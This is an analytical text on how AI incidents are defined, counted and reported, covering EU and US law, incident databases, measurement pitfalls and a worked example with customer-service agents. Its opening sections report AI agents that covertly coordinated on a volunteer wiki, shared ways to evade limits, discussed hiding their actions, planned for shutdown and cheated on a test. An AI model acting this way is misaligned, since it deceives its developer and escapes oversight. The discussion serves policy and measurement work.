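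The draft guidance's 5% rule for property damage was written for Article 73 but interprets the same definition. It is hard to apply to a volunteer wiki, which may have no purchase price. If the price is zero, any damage exceeds 5% of it, and if the rule needs a real price, no damage to a free website can count. Valuing the clean-up work makes more sense. At an assumed €40 an hour, 20 hours come to €800, which is a nuisance for a volunteer but not serious by most standards.

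Under SB 53, only the deception trigger could apply. The agents shared ways to evade limits and discussed hiding what they did, which looks like an attempt to subvert their developer's controls. Their test was about web research, so the exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception probably doesn't apply. The remaining question is whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

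Thousands of agents coordinated for weeks, out of their developer's sight, and some planned for a shutdown. A dangerous system would need these abilities, but the agents used them to cheat on a test for a better score, which is far from catastrophic. On the public evidence, the incident probably doesn't meet this part of SB 53, but two informed people with the same evidence could easily disagree, so this part of the law is not very resolvable.

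| Definition | Does the wiki count? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident | Probably not | None of the four harms is clearly serious enough |
| Near miss under the Code | Doubtful | It is unclear which serious harm came close |
| SB 53 | Probably not | Whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Probably not | The same question, and the law is not yet in force |
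| RAISE Act, as first passed | Possibly | Agents acted on their own, but the evidence of increased risk is disputed |

The OECD's monitor had no such difficulty. Its entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), labels the episode an incident because the agents harmed property and disrupted an online community. The OECD's general definition doesn't require harm to property to be serious, so the label is reasonable. (The entry, which a language model wrote, also places the events in 2024, two years too early.)

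OpenAI may therefore have reported something it did not have to. Hennis suggests that a company might do this because, under the Code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it less risky to report a doubtful case. OpenAI had also just said publicly that the industry needed standards for disclosing such events, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad.

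### What companies count

A company's own policy can set a lower reporting threshold than the law, because an internal report takes little effort and carries no penalty. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has an incident response plan that covers a broad range of safety incidents, which staff may learn about from automated monitoring, colleagues, users, regulators or the press. Staff assess and investigate each incident, then determine separately whether any law requires a report.

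Separating the two questions is good design because it lets engineers start fixing a problem before lawyers have classified it. But the framework's section on incidents does not give the plan's definition of a safety incident, so outsiders can't check whether the wiki met that definition or whether OpenAI has since changed it.

OpenAI also uses more than one threshold for severe harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, refers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident that killed 500 people would count as severe under the first document but not the second. OpenAI acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anyone who uses a company's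 threshold should therefore name the document and its date.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, takes a third approach. It commits the company to tracking, investigating and disclosing cases of misalignment, and came with six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour from the previous six months. This threshold depends on what a model did rather than on the damage that followed, so conduct like that on DseWiki would qualify much more easily. However, the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which behaviour counts as "concerning". Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI is also introducing a process for raising safety issues internally.

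Other developers have tied notification to a model's abilities. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform governments if a model reached a critical level of capability that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protection than the company's basic standard. Both commitments can give earlier warning than any incident report because they apply before anything has gone wrong. The wiki would not have triggered either one, because the concern there was the agents' behavior, and even a fairly weak model can edit a web page.

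### The Commission's questions

The Commission has sought information itself rather than relying on the companies' own reports. It first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' intrusions into outside organisations became public in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient.

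In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The first of these questions cannot be answered without a definition. If OpenAI counted only serious incidents as the Act defines them, it might leave out the wiki. If it counted every unauthorised use of an outside website, the wiki and the ten other sites would add at least eleven incidents to the count. A regulator that asks for a number should include its counting rule, because otherwise two companies with identical records could give very different answers.

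By early December the Commission was still assessing the answers. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the intrusions could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, though legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far.

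The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". That phrase plainly includes a company trying out a new system on members of the public. It less clearly includes a test that was meant to stay in the laboratory but didn't. A reporting law can avoid this ambiguity by covering any effect outside the test.

### Narrow triggers, broad triggers and two tiers

If the trigger is narrow, such as a death, a company knows exactly what it must report. A narrow trigger also produces few reports, so officials can read each one carefully, and it makes a failure to report easier to punish. But the warning often comes after the harm. DseWiki was already receiving large numbers of edits in June, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI considers the two events unrelated, but both involved agents that found an unauthorised way to communicate during a test. A regulator who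 had heard about the first might have asked how the company was isolating its agents.

Broad triggers would catch more such signs, but a regulator can miss them among the other reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers see 1,000 odd events a year, ten of which are real warnings of something serious. A narrow rule produces three reports, two of them real warnings, while a broad rule produces 309 reports, nine of them real warnings. The regulator has enough staff to investigate 50 reports a year.

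| Rule | Reports received | Real warnings among them | Real warnings that staff investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Broad, with 50 reports chosen at random | 309 | 9 | 50 × 9 / 309 ≈ 1.5 |
| Broad, with short notices sorted first | 309 | 9 | 6, if sorting puts six of the nine in the top 50 |

The broad rule collects more than four times as many real warnings as the narrow one, but it does slightly worse if officials have no way to sort the reports. It does much better if they can tell from a short notice which events deserve attention. The case for a broad rule therefore depends on the regulator's ability to sort reports, which most discussions of thresholds leave out.

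A two-tier rule separates serious harms from other events at the point of reporting. Under the lower tier, companies submit a short notice, perhaps one page, about any event that meets a broad definition. The notice carries no presumption of fault, and a company can be punished only for hiding an event. The upper tier requires a full report by a fixed deadline for a short list of serious harms. The Code already has something like this structure, but the information collected under its lower tier stays inside the company. If near misses triple, the AI Office may learn of it only when the company chooses to revise its framework.

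Governments that want to warn one another about incidents can use a similar design with three outcomes. An event outside the scheme's scope needs no action. An immediate threat leads straight to escalation, in which governments mobilise together. For anything else, officials assess how severe the harm is, and a moderate case leads to an alert, in which governments share information or offer help without a full response. The wiki would probably merit an alert at most, because agents had crossed borders and used many sites. If the scheme allowed only an emergency response or no action, officials would have to take no action on the wiki.

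Two tiers also create two boundaries to dispute, and a company might file everything as a minor notice to avoid the full report. The drafter can limit this by specifying when a notice automatically triggers a full report, for example when the same behaviour appears on more than five outside systems within 90 days. The wiki case would have met that threshold once the other ten sites were discovered, and no one would have had to decide whether a moderator's lost evenings amounted to serious harm.

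The lower tier should also accept reports from outsiders. DseWiki's moderator noticed the problem in June, long before the researchers did, but had no obvious place to report it and no way to know whose agents were involved. Reporting laws mostly require companies to inform governments. It would help if they also required companies to contact the owners of affected systems, which would have given Leitner an explanation.

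Conduct is probably the best trigger for the lower tier. A draft clause might require a notice whenever "a model acts on an outside system without the owner's permission". Under that wording, OpenAI could argue that its agents had permission to edit DseWiki, because anyone may edit the site. Adding "or continues after the owner has tried to stop it" would cover this case, since the moderator's deletions are on record. A notice would still not be required when an agent corrects one spelling mistake on Wikipedia at a user's request.

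## Counting incidents and measuring how the definition changes the rate

The 100,000 travellers whom a chatbot misled about refunds could be counted as one incident or 100,000, even if everyone agrees that each loss qualifies as harm. Until a definition specifies which way to count, nobody can tell whether incidents are becoming more common.

### What counts as one incident

AIID counts each event once, however many articles describe it. Atherton and McGregor distinguish a report, which is one source document, from an incident, which is the editors' summary of what happened. In their example, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates. The regulator's notice becomes another report under the same incident, and AIID usually adds lawsuits, recalls and fines to the original incident too. If these counted as new incidents, a case that went to court might count three times,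 and an identical case in which nobody could afford a lawyer only once.

Repeated failures are harder to count. McGregor and colleagues proposed variants, AIID's category for close repeats of a known incident, because editors could not write up each one by hand. If someone reported every case of a checkpoint's facial recognition misidentifying a Palestinian, each case would become a variant with an extended number. For example, AIID:500.7 would be the seventh variant of incident 500. Variants still meet the definition of an incident, so anyone who counts only the main records will undercount incidents.

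The 2026 guide leaves editors some discretion. They should not normally call an event a variant if nobody knows which system was involved, and they can open a new incident if merging would hide a distinct place, actor or historical significance. The misled travellers' cases would probably count as one incident with many variants. But if one traveller won a landmark ruling, editors could reasonably record her case as a separate incident, so the count depends partly on how significant they consider a case.

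A coordinated campaign can be one incident if the same people pursue one objective with the same tools and targets. Editors can also open a separate record for a single event within the campaign if it has, for example, its own date, victim or consequence. Paeth and colleagues describe both kinds of record for Russian disinformation. Some AIID records cover broad efforts, such as one to weaken Western support for Ukraine, while another covers a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Having both kinds helps people search the database, but a researcher who adds up the records may count the same deepfake twice. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to link such records, which lets the researcher find the overlap and exclude either the campaign records or the single-event records.

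Sources often lack the detail editors need to separate events. Paeth and colleagues point to car crashes whose reports contain no distinguishing technical details, so investigators and journalists group them together. One AIID record covers a regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. A simple count gives that record the same weight as a record of one lawyer citing an invented precedent. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal could be counted as one incident or as one for each family, and Paeth and colleagues note this tension but don't resolve it. For harm spread across a whole society, there may be no individual events to count.

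A definition can avoid most of this trouble by requiring each record to include the number of separate harmful events and the number of people harmed. The travellers would then appear as one incident with 100,000 events and 100,000 victims, and readers could use whichever number suits their question.

### Merging three databases

Duplicates multiply when researchers combine databases, because the same event often appears in several. Allmendinger and colleagues, who pooled the three collections as they stood in early September 2026, merged the records in five steps:

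1. Join records that share an AIID number or link to the same article.
2. Have a language model screen the remaining OECD events, dropping any in which no harm occurred or AI played no part.
3. Group records with similar wording whose dates are within 45 days of each other.
4. Have the model divide each group into separate incidents.
5. Compare possible duplicates that these steps kept apart, including pairs that human editors had recorded separately, and merge a pair only if at least two of three checks agree.

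The model was instructed to keep records separate when it was unclear whether they described the same incident, because wrongly merging them would remove an incident from the count, while failing to merge them would only leave a duplicate. The total is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

The merging and screening made a large difference. By mid-2026 the OECD's monitor had 14,530 entries, according to Mengesha and colleagues, of which it labelled 9,218 as incidents and the rest as hazards. Allmendinger and colleagues ended up with only 6,129 incidents that came from the monitor alone, about a third fewer than its own labels would suggest. (The comparison is rough, because the two counts have different dates and the study starts in 2016.)

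*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used 9,705 entries, each represented by one news article, from the same three collections. Allmendinger and colleagues' similar total of 9,001 is a count of merged incidents, not entries.

The title of Allmendinger and colleagues' study mentions only 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents because the rest could not be used to study what companies tell investors. Only 2,230 involved a company that files reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and 329 of those lacked a suitable filing before or after the incident. This selection changed the mix of incidents. Malicious use made up 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, largely because records of scams often name no company. Failures and limitations of AI systems rose from 13% to 30%. Using the smaller set to estimate how common malicious use is would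 give a figure about five times too low.

The breadth of a category also matters. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether a company had ever disclosed the type of risk behind each incident, then repeated the comparison with broader types of risk.

| What counts as disclosing the risk | All incidents with no disclosure | System failures with no disclosure | Harms to society with no disclosure |
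|---|---|---|---|
| The same one of 24 risk types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| The same one of 7 broad domains | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any harm from AI | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Every row uses the same incidents and filings. Allmendinger and colleagues prefer the 24 types because, with broader ones, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as disclosing damage to the whole information ecosystem. That is a good reason, but the 98% figure still depends partly on the choice of categories. Companies disclose system failures more often than harms to society at all three category widths, so that finding is more robust.

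### Four reasons for a rising count

Suppose a database has 50 incidents one year and 100 the next. The count is the product of four things:

recorded count = exposure × harm per exposure × share reported × share that meets the definition

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations or miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw counts mix exposure, harm per exposure and reporting. The definition adds a fourth factor, the share of reported harms it covers. In this invented example, each of the last three rows doubles the original count.

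| | Conversations | Harms per million | Share reported | Share that meets the definition | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original year | 10 million | 100 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| More use of a safer chatbot | 40 million | 50 | 10% | 50% | 100 |
| More press attention | 10 million | 100 | 20% | 50% | 100 |
| Broader definition | 10 million | 100 | 10% | 100% | 100 |

When people use a safer chatbot more, the incident count doubles even though each conversation is half as likely to cause harm. The number of people harmed also doubles, from 1,000 to 2,000. When the count doubles because of more press attention or a broader definition, the number of people harmed stays the same.

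If the share reported and the share that meets the definition both stay constant, they cancel out when researchers compare two years, so Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals. But the shares often change, as when AIID issues a new guide or the OECD relabels old records. They also affect each other. Journalists are more likely to report a death than a $40 loss, so a definition that covers only deaths will have a higher share reported than one that covers both. A researcher therefore can't estimate the share reported under one definition and reuse it under another.

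The OECD partly corrects for press interest by showing incidents as a percentage of all AI news events. It notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of AI news. This percentage helps in judging whether journalists have become preoccupied with AI failures, but it does not measure the rate of harm, because more stories about product launches would lower it without making anyone safer.

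### Harm that never reaches a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record that survives and pass it to someone who will report it. The database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If 70% of the cases that reached each stage passed it, 0.7⁶ ≈ 12% of all cases would appear in the database.

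Some incidents are more likely to be recorded than others. An American chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral in English will very probably be recorded. A credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country probably won't be, because each loss is hard to see and no victim can afford to pursue it. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that the company might eventually replace such a model without anyone naming the pattern. The OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably contains only a subset of the world's incidents.

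Companies could fill some of these gaps, but they have legal reasons not to. An article from the AI Incident Database argues that a company that records harms from its AI may create evidence for lawsuits against it. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without the word "harm". A wave of lawsuits could therefore increase the number of press reports while making companies' own records less informative.

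The resulting numbers can differ widely, as they do for investment scams. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many US residents lost money in 2025 to scams that used deepfakes.

| What they counted for 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 21 |
| Investment fraud complaints to the FBI that mention AI | About 4,400 |
| Complaints about a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media | About 62,000 |
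| The same type of fraud, adjusted for victims who don't complain | About 1.24 million |

The count rises from 4,400 to 62,000 because the definition changes from complaints that mention AI to a kind of scam that often uses it. The 1.24 million figure adds an estimate of unreported cases, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. None of the four numbers is simply wrong, but readers would learn very little from a headline that gave one of them without its definition.

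Late reports also make the most recent year look better than it was, so an apparent fall may disappear once they arrive. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date in the database, the median gap was 117 days, and for a quarter of them it exceeded 485 days. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, which charts AIID's yearly totals, warns that the numbers for past years keep changing.

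### The SORT framework

Mengesha and colleagues monitor incidents with a four-part question called SORT, after subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. After fixing the question, the analyst estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the range covers more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst should abstain. Otherwise, the analyst uses the two trends to place the question in one of four categories.

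| | Exposure is rising | Exposure is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure is rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure is falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Changing which group is counted can reverse a trend. In data that Mengesha and colleagues took from the telecoms company Verizon, confirmed data breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 from one year to the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The numbers for large organisations are noisy, partly because the size of many victims was unknown, and Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify the trend.

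### Counting chatbot conversations about self-harm

The main SORT case study covers chatbots that encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when US users seek support. Its counts grew at very different rates from 2024 to 2025.

| Count | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harmful events that a language model read in those records | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | About 5,000 to 55,000 times |
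| Matching records in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | About 10 times |
| Individual cases among the OECD records | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

The jump to at least 10,014 comes almost entirely from two records. The AIID's two records from 2024 were both individual suicides. Of its twelve from 2025, six were individual cases, three described safety tests, and three were composite reports, which summarise many events at once. One composite report was OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and another assessed chatbot characters that seemed to promote harm. A single composite report can thus outweigh every individual case in the database, even though its count may not measure harm. The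 number of users who show signs of suicidal thinking, for example, is closer to a measure of exposure, since the chatbot may have answered them well.

The OECD monitor's records included composite reports and duplicates. After Mengesha and colleagues removed these, the 77 records from 2025 fell to three individual cases with four victims, and the eight from 2024 fell to one case.

To estimate the real numbers, they started from OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to their estimates of weekly US chatbot users, which were 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then used OpenAI's figures to estimate that about 60% of ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, about 20% in August and September, and about 8% after that.

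By these estimates, the share of conversations with a harmful response fell from 60% in 2024 to about 33% in 2025. Harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million, but exposure tripled, so the classification is Mitigating.

The classification is uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They ran random simulations within those ranges and gave Mitigating a weight of 58.6%, Unclassifiable 31.6% and Escalating 9.8%.

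The estimates also depend on whether OpenAI's figures apply to other companies. If the others had a third of the conversations in 2025 and their chatbots did not improve at all, there would have been about 5.1 million harmful conversations, or 42% of the total, which is still well below 60%. The direction of the trend therefore holds even under a fairly pessimistic assumption. The totals are less certain because OpenAI measured its replies on "challenging" conversations, and chatbots may do better on ordinary ones.

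### When classification errors swamp rare harm

Nobody can read 12 million conversations, so developers and researchers increasingly use language models to find the harmful ones. This works badly when harm is rare, even if the model is quite accurate.

Suppose 50 of 100,000 conversations are harmful. A model used as the judge flags 90% of the harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the harmless ones (its specificity).

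- Harmful conversations flagged: 50 × 0.9 = 45
- Harmless conversations flagged: 99,950 × 0.05 ≈ 4,998
- Total flagged: about 5,043

Fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are harmful, and the apparent rate of harm is about 5%, while the true rate is 0.05%. The trend is just as unreliable. If the number of harmful conversations doubles to 100, the number flagged rises by less than 1%, to 5,085. If instead an update to the judge lowers its specificity from 95% to 94%, the number flagged rises by about 20%, even though the number of harmful conversations has not changed.

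The Rogan–Gladen correction, a standard formula in epidemiology, adjusts for these errors:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.050425 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0005, or 50 conversations in 100,000, which is the true rate. The result is correct only because the example assumes that the specificity is known exactly, and small errors in the specificity ruin the estimate.

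| Specificity used in the correction | Estimated harmful conversations |
|---|---|
| 94.9% | −68 |
| 95.0% (the true value) | 50 |
| 95.1% | 167 |

Measuring a specificity of 95% to within a tenth of a percentage point would require checking the judge against about 180,000 conversations known to be harmless, which is more than the whole set. With a more realistic 1,000, the uncertainty is about 1.4 points either way, or roughly 1,600 conversations in the set. Statisticians usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but this only hides how imprecise the estimate is.

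Agreement scores can make a judge look more reliable than it is. MIT reports that its classifier agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, though MIT expects some errors to remain. Mengesha and colleagues found that their model agreed with people on AIID records slightly better than people agreed with one another (0.81 against 0.68 for chatbot cases, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they drew matching and non-matching records separately, so matches were probably far more common in their sample than in the database. A model can do well on such a sample and still produce mostly false alarms when only one case in 2,000 is real.

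A better method is to use the model to narrow the search and then have people read everything it flags. Reading 5,043 conversations is tedious but feasible. The readers need to be very accurate, because if they wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless ones, they will add 50 false cases to the 45 real ones. Having two people independently read each apparent case would remove most of the false ones. To estimate how many harmful conversations the model misses, researchers can plant known examples. A random sample of the conversations it didn't flag won't help much, since only about five of those 95,000 are harmful.

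### What driverless cars show

Driverless cars are the best-measured comparison because US companies have had to report crashes since 2021 and some publish how far their cars have driven. Even with this data, a change in the reporting rule can be mistaken for a change in safety.

The road safety regulator NHTSA (the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration) used to require a report of any driverless car crash that caused injury or property damage, according to the law firm Buchalter's summary, *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). Even a scratched bumper made a crash reportable. In 2025 NHTSA added a minimum amount of property damage for less severe crashes and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information. Both changes reduce the number of reports without preventing any crashes. NHTSA says the new rule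 took effect on 16 June 2025, and it publishes data from before and after the change in separate files.

Mengesha and colleagues compared crash reports from 2024 and 2025 without mentioning the new rule. They counted 537 reports over an estimated 57 million driverless miles in 2024, and 1,021 over an estimated 187 million in 2025. The rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 reports per million miles, and they gave Mitigating a weight of 91%.

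At the 2024 rate, the cars would have had about 1,760 reportable crashes in 2025, 740 more than companies reported. If 60% of the year's miles came after the change, the new rule would have had to remove about 70% of the reports from that period to explain the whole fall. That is a lot, though not impossible, since most of the reports concerned property damage rather than injuries. Some of the improvement is probably real, but 91% confidence is too high.

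The mileage is uncertain as well. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the industry's total miles from Waymo's, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share, 49% and 68%. The lower share gives about 4.4 reports per million miles in 2025 and the higher share about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, but the drop ranges from about a fifth to more than half.

A fairer comparison would use only crashes reportable under both versions of the rule, such as those in which an airbag deployed. NHTSA also found that companies had sometimes confused driverless systems with driver assistance, and its charts now sort crashes by the type of system engaged just before the crash. A crash can therefore move from one chart to another without any new information about how it happened.

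The crash definition also affects how Waymo compares with its rivals. Mengesha and colleagues report that Waymo accounts for 68% of driverless crash reports, but its share of the miles, estimated from mileage data, is 49%. At face value, these figures mean that Waymo's cars have about 2.2 times as many reported crashes per mile as its rivals' cars. This could be because Waymo's cars crash more, because they drive on busier streets, or because Waymo reports minor scrapes more carefully. Comparing only injury crashes would reduce the effect of reporting differences, since a company is less likely to overlook an injury than a scratch.

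Comparisons with human drivers need even more care. Drivers often settle small collisions without calling the police, so human crash records omit many of the events that a driverless company had to report. With invented numbers, the same fleet can look either safer or more dangerous than human drivers:

| Crashes counted, per million miles | Driverless | Human | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
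| Company reports compared with police reports | 5 | 4 | 25% more crashes |
| Every collision, however minor | 5 | 10 | 50% fewer |
| Crashes with an injury | 0.3 | 1.5 | 80% fewer |

Only the comparison of company reports with police reports is a mistake, because it applies a different definition to each side. The other two comparisons are valid but answer different questions. The choice between them also depends on how long each answer takes to get. At 0.3 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet would have to drive more than 300 million miles to have 100 injury crashes, but only 20 million to have 100 collisions of any kind.

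## Drafting and testing a definition: a worked example

Suppose a consumer group wants to report every quarter how often companies' AI service agents cause customers to lose money or access to their accounts. Most of these harms are subtle, because the sums are small, companies often refund them, and outsiders can't easily see what the agent did. The group's first draft reads, "An incident occurs when an AI agent seriously fails a customer." The group, its cases and its numbers are invented, but the findings from named studies are real.

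### Eight cases that split two readers

The group collects 40 complaint files, of which 24 look clear and 16 look hard. It sets aside half of each kind for a later test. Two readers, Ana and Ben, separately classify the other 20 and write a one-line reason for each answer.

They agree on all 12 clear files, classifying six as incidents and six as not incidents. The incidents include a case where an agent cancels the wrong customer's flight and she has to buy a new ticket for $900. An agent misspelling a customer's name is among the six that are not. They disagree on all eight hard files.

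| Case | What happened | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refunded loss | The agent tells a customer that she can cancel a hotel room free of charge. She cancels it to book a cheaper one and loses $220, which the hotel refunds 12 days later. | No: she got her money back | Yes: the agent misinformed her |
| 2. Manipulated agent | A fraudster persuades the agent to change the email address on a customer's account, then spends her $300 of store credit. | Yes: she lost $300 | No: the fraudster did it |
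| 3. Human approval | The agent wrongly flags an account as fraudulent. An employee approves the closure after four seconds, and the customer can't log in for six days. | Yes: he lost his account | No: the employee decided |
| 4. Tiny repeated loss | The agent charges 6,000 customers a $2.50 delivery fee that the company had abolished. | No: nobody lost much | Yes: it made 6,000 wrong charges |
| 5. No logs | A customer says the agent told her, before she paid, that a $400 course was refundable. The company refuses a refund and has deleted the chat. | Yes: she lost $400 | No: nothing shows what the agent wrote |
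| 6. Empty promise | The agent promises a $500 goodwill credit, far above its limit. The company refuses to pay, and the customer has not spent anything because of the promise. | No: she is no worse off | Yes: the promise was false |
| 7. Misleading instructions | On the company's orders, the agent says that a refused refund is "with Finance". The customer waits and misses the deadline for a $130 claim that her bank would have paid. | Yes: she lost $130 | No: the agent followed orders |
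| 8. Wrong order | A customer asks about one order and the agent checks another. An employee corrects the mistake 20 minutes later. | No: nothing came of it | Yes: the agent got it wrong |

The reasons show that Ana looks at what happened to the customer and Ben at how the agent behaved. Both are fair readings of "fails", so telling the readers to be more careful would not help. The group has to decide which it means. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar process at AIAAIC, where volunteers labelled cases separately, compared the ones they had labelled differently and revised the definitions each week.

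Cases like these are realistic. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tests agents on a refund above the permitted limit and on an instruction to tell customers that a denied refund is with Finance. Case 8 resembles a real conversation in *CARE* (2026), a study of customer-service agents. The customer named one merchant, and the agent reported on an order from another. *CARE* also describes a conversation that only looked like a failure. The customer was frustrated, the agent never gave a refund status, and the order on screen came from the wrong merchant. But the agent had no order number, and its rules required it to ask the customer to pick the order rather than guess. A pilot should include files of both real and apparent failures, because readers who rely on a customer's tone will confuse the two.

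### Cohen's kappa

Ana and Ben agree on 12 of 20 files, or 60%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two people tossing coins would agree on about half. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The agreement score is 1 when the two readers agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. The calculation starts from a table of both readers' answers.

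| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Ana: no | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

- Observed agreement: (6 + 6) / 20 = 0.60
- Chance that both say yes: 10/20 × 10/20 = 0.25
- Chance that both say no: 10/20 × 10/20 = 0.25
- Expected agreement: 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50
- Kappa: (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20

The readers therefore achieved only a fifth of the possible agreement beyond chance.

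### The revised definition

The group wants to measure harm to customers, so it chooses a definition closer to Ana's reading. This is the full text of version 1.0:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI service agent gives a customer wrong information, or takes or recommends a wrong action on a customer's account. "Wrong" means contrary to the facts, the company's published terms or the account holder's instructions. An AI service agent is software that uses a language model or similar system to answer customers or handle their accounts. |
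| Threshold | Within 90 days of the first error, (a) one customer loses at least $100; (b) one customer loses access to an account or paid service for at least 72 hours in a row; or (c) customers together lose at least $10,000, leaving out anyone who loses less than $1. Count losses before refunds. A promised benefit that the company did not owe is not a loss. |
| Cause | The loss would probably not have happened if the agent had given correct information or acted correctly. The error still counts if another cause would have been enough to produce the loss by itself, or if an employee approved the error without substantial changes. |
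| Provoked cases | Count the event whoever provoked the error, but ignore losses to anyone who provoked it deliberately. Exclude tests that affect no real customer. Record who provoked the error, if anyone, and whether they intended the loss. |
| Unit | Errors by one company's agent that share a cause are one incident if they happen within 90 days of the first. Record the number of customers, the money lost and the hours of lost access. |
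| Evidence | A "yes" needs a dated record of what the agent wrote or did, such as a log, screenshot or email, and a dated record of the loss. Readers quote the passage that supports each condition. A missing log is not evidence that the agent made no error. |
| Adjudicator | Two readers with no ties to the company classify each file separately. If they disagree, a panel of three votes on each condition. |
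| Deadline | Evidence counts if it arrives within 180 days of the first error. The group publishes its answer within another 30 days and does not reopen it. |
| Outcome | "Yes" if the evidence supports every condition; "no" if it shows that any condition fails; otherwise "unclear". |

Some of these rules have precedents. The rule on quotations follows Allmendinger and colleagues, whose coding instructions void any label if its supporting quotation is not in the file. Their coders answer "unknown" when no passage supports a label. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of AI agent failures, likewise counts an impact only when a real party suffered a real consequence. It separately records whether an adversary triggered the event and flags cases where the agent's causal role is debatable.

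Version 1.0 gives these answers for the eight cases:

| Case | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refunded loss | Yes | The $220 counts before the refund |
| 2. Manipulated agent | Yes | The fraudster provoked the error, but the customer did not |
| 3. Human approval | Yes | Six days is more than 72 hours, and the employee changed nothing |
| 4. Tiny repeated loss | Yes | This is one incident with 6,000 customers and a total loss of $15,000 |
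| 5. No logs | Unclear | A receipt shows the loss, but no record shows what the agent wrote |
| 6. Empty promise | No | The company did not owe the credit, so the customer lost nothing |
| 7. Misleading instructions | Yes | The statement was false and cost the customer $130, whoever ordered it |
| 8. Wrong order | No | The customer lost neither money nor access |

These answers match Ana's in five cases and Ben's in two, so the group has not simply adopted one reader's view. Case 7 also shows that the provocation field needs "the company" as an option, alongside attackers, users and testers.

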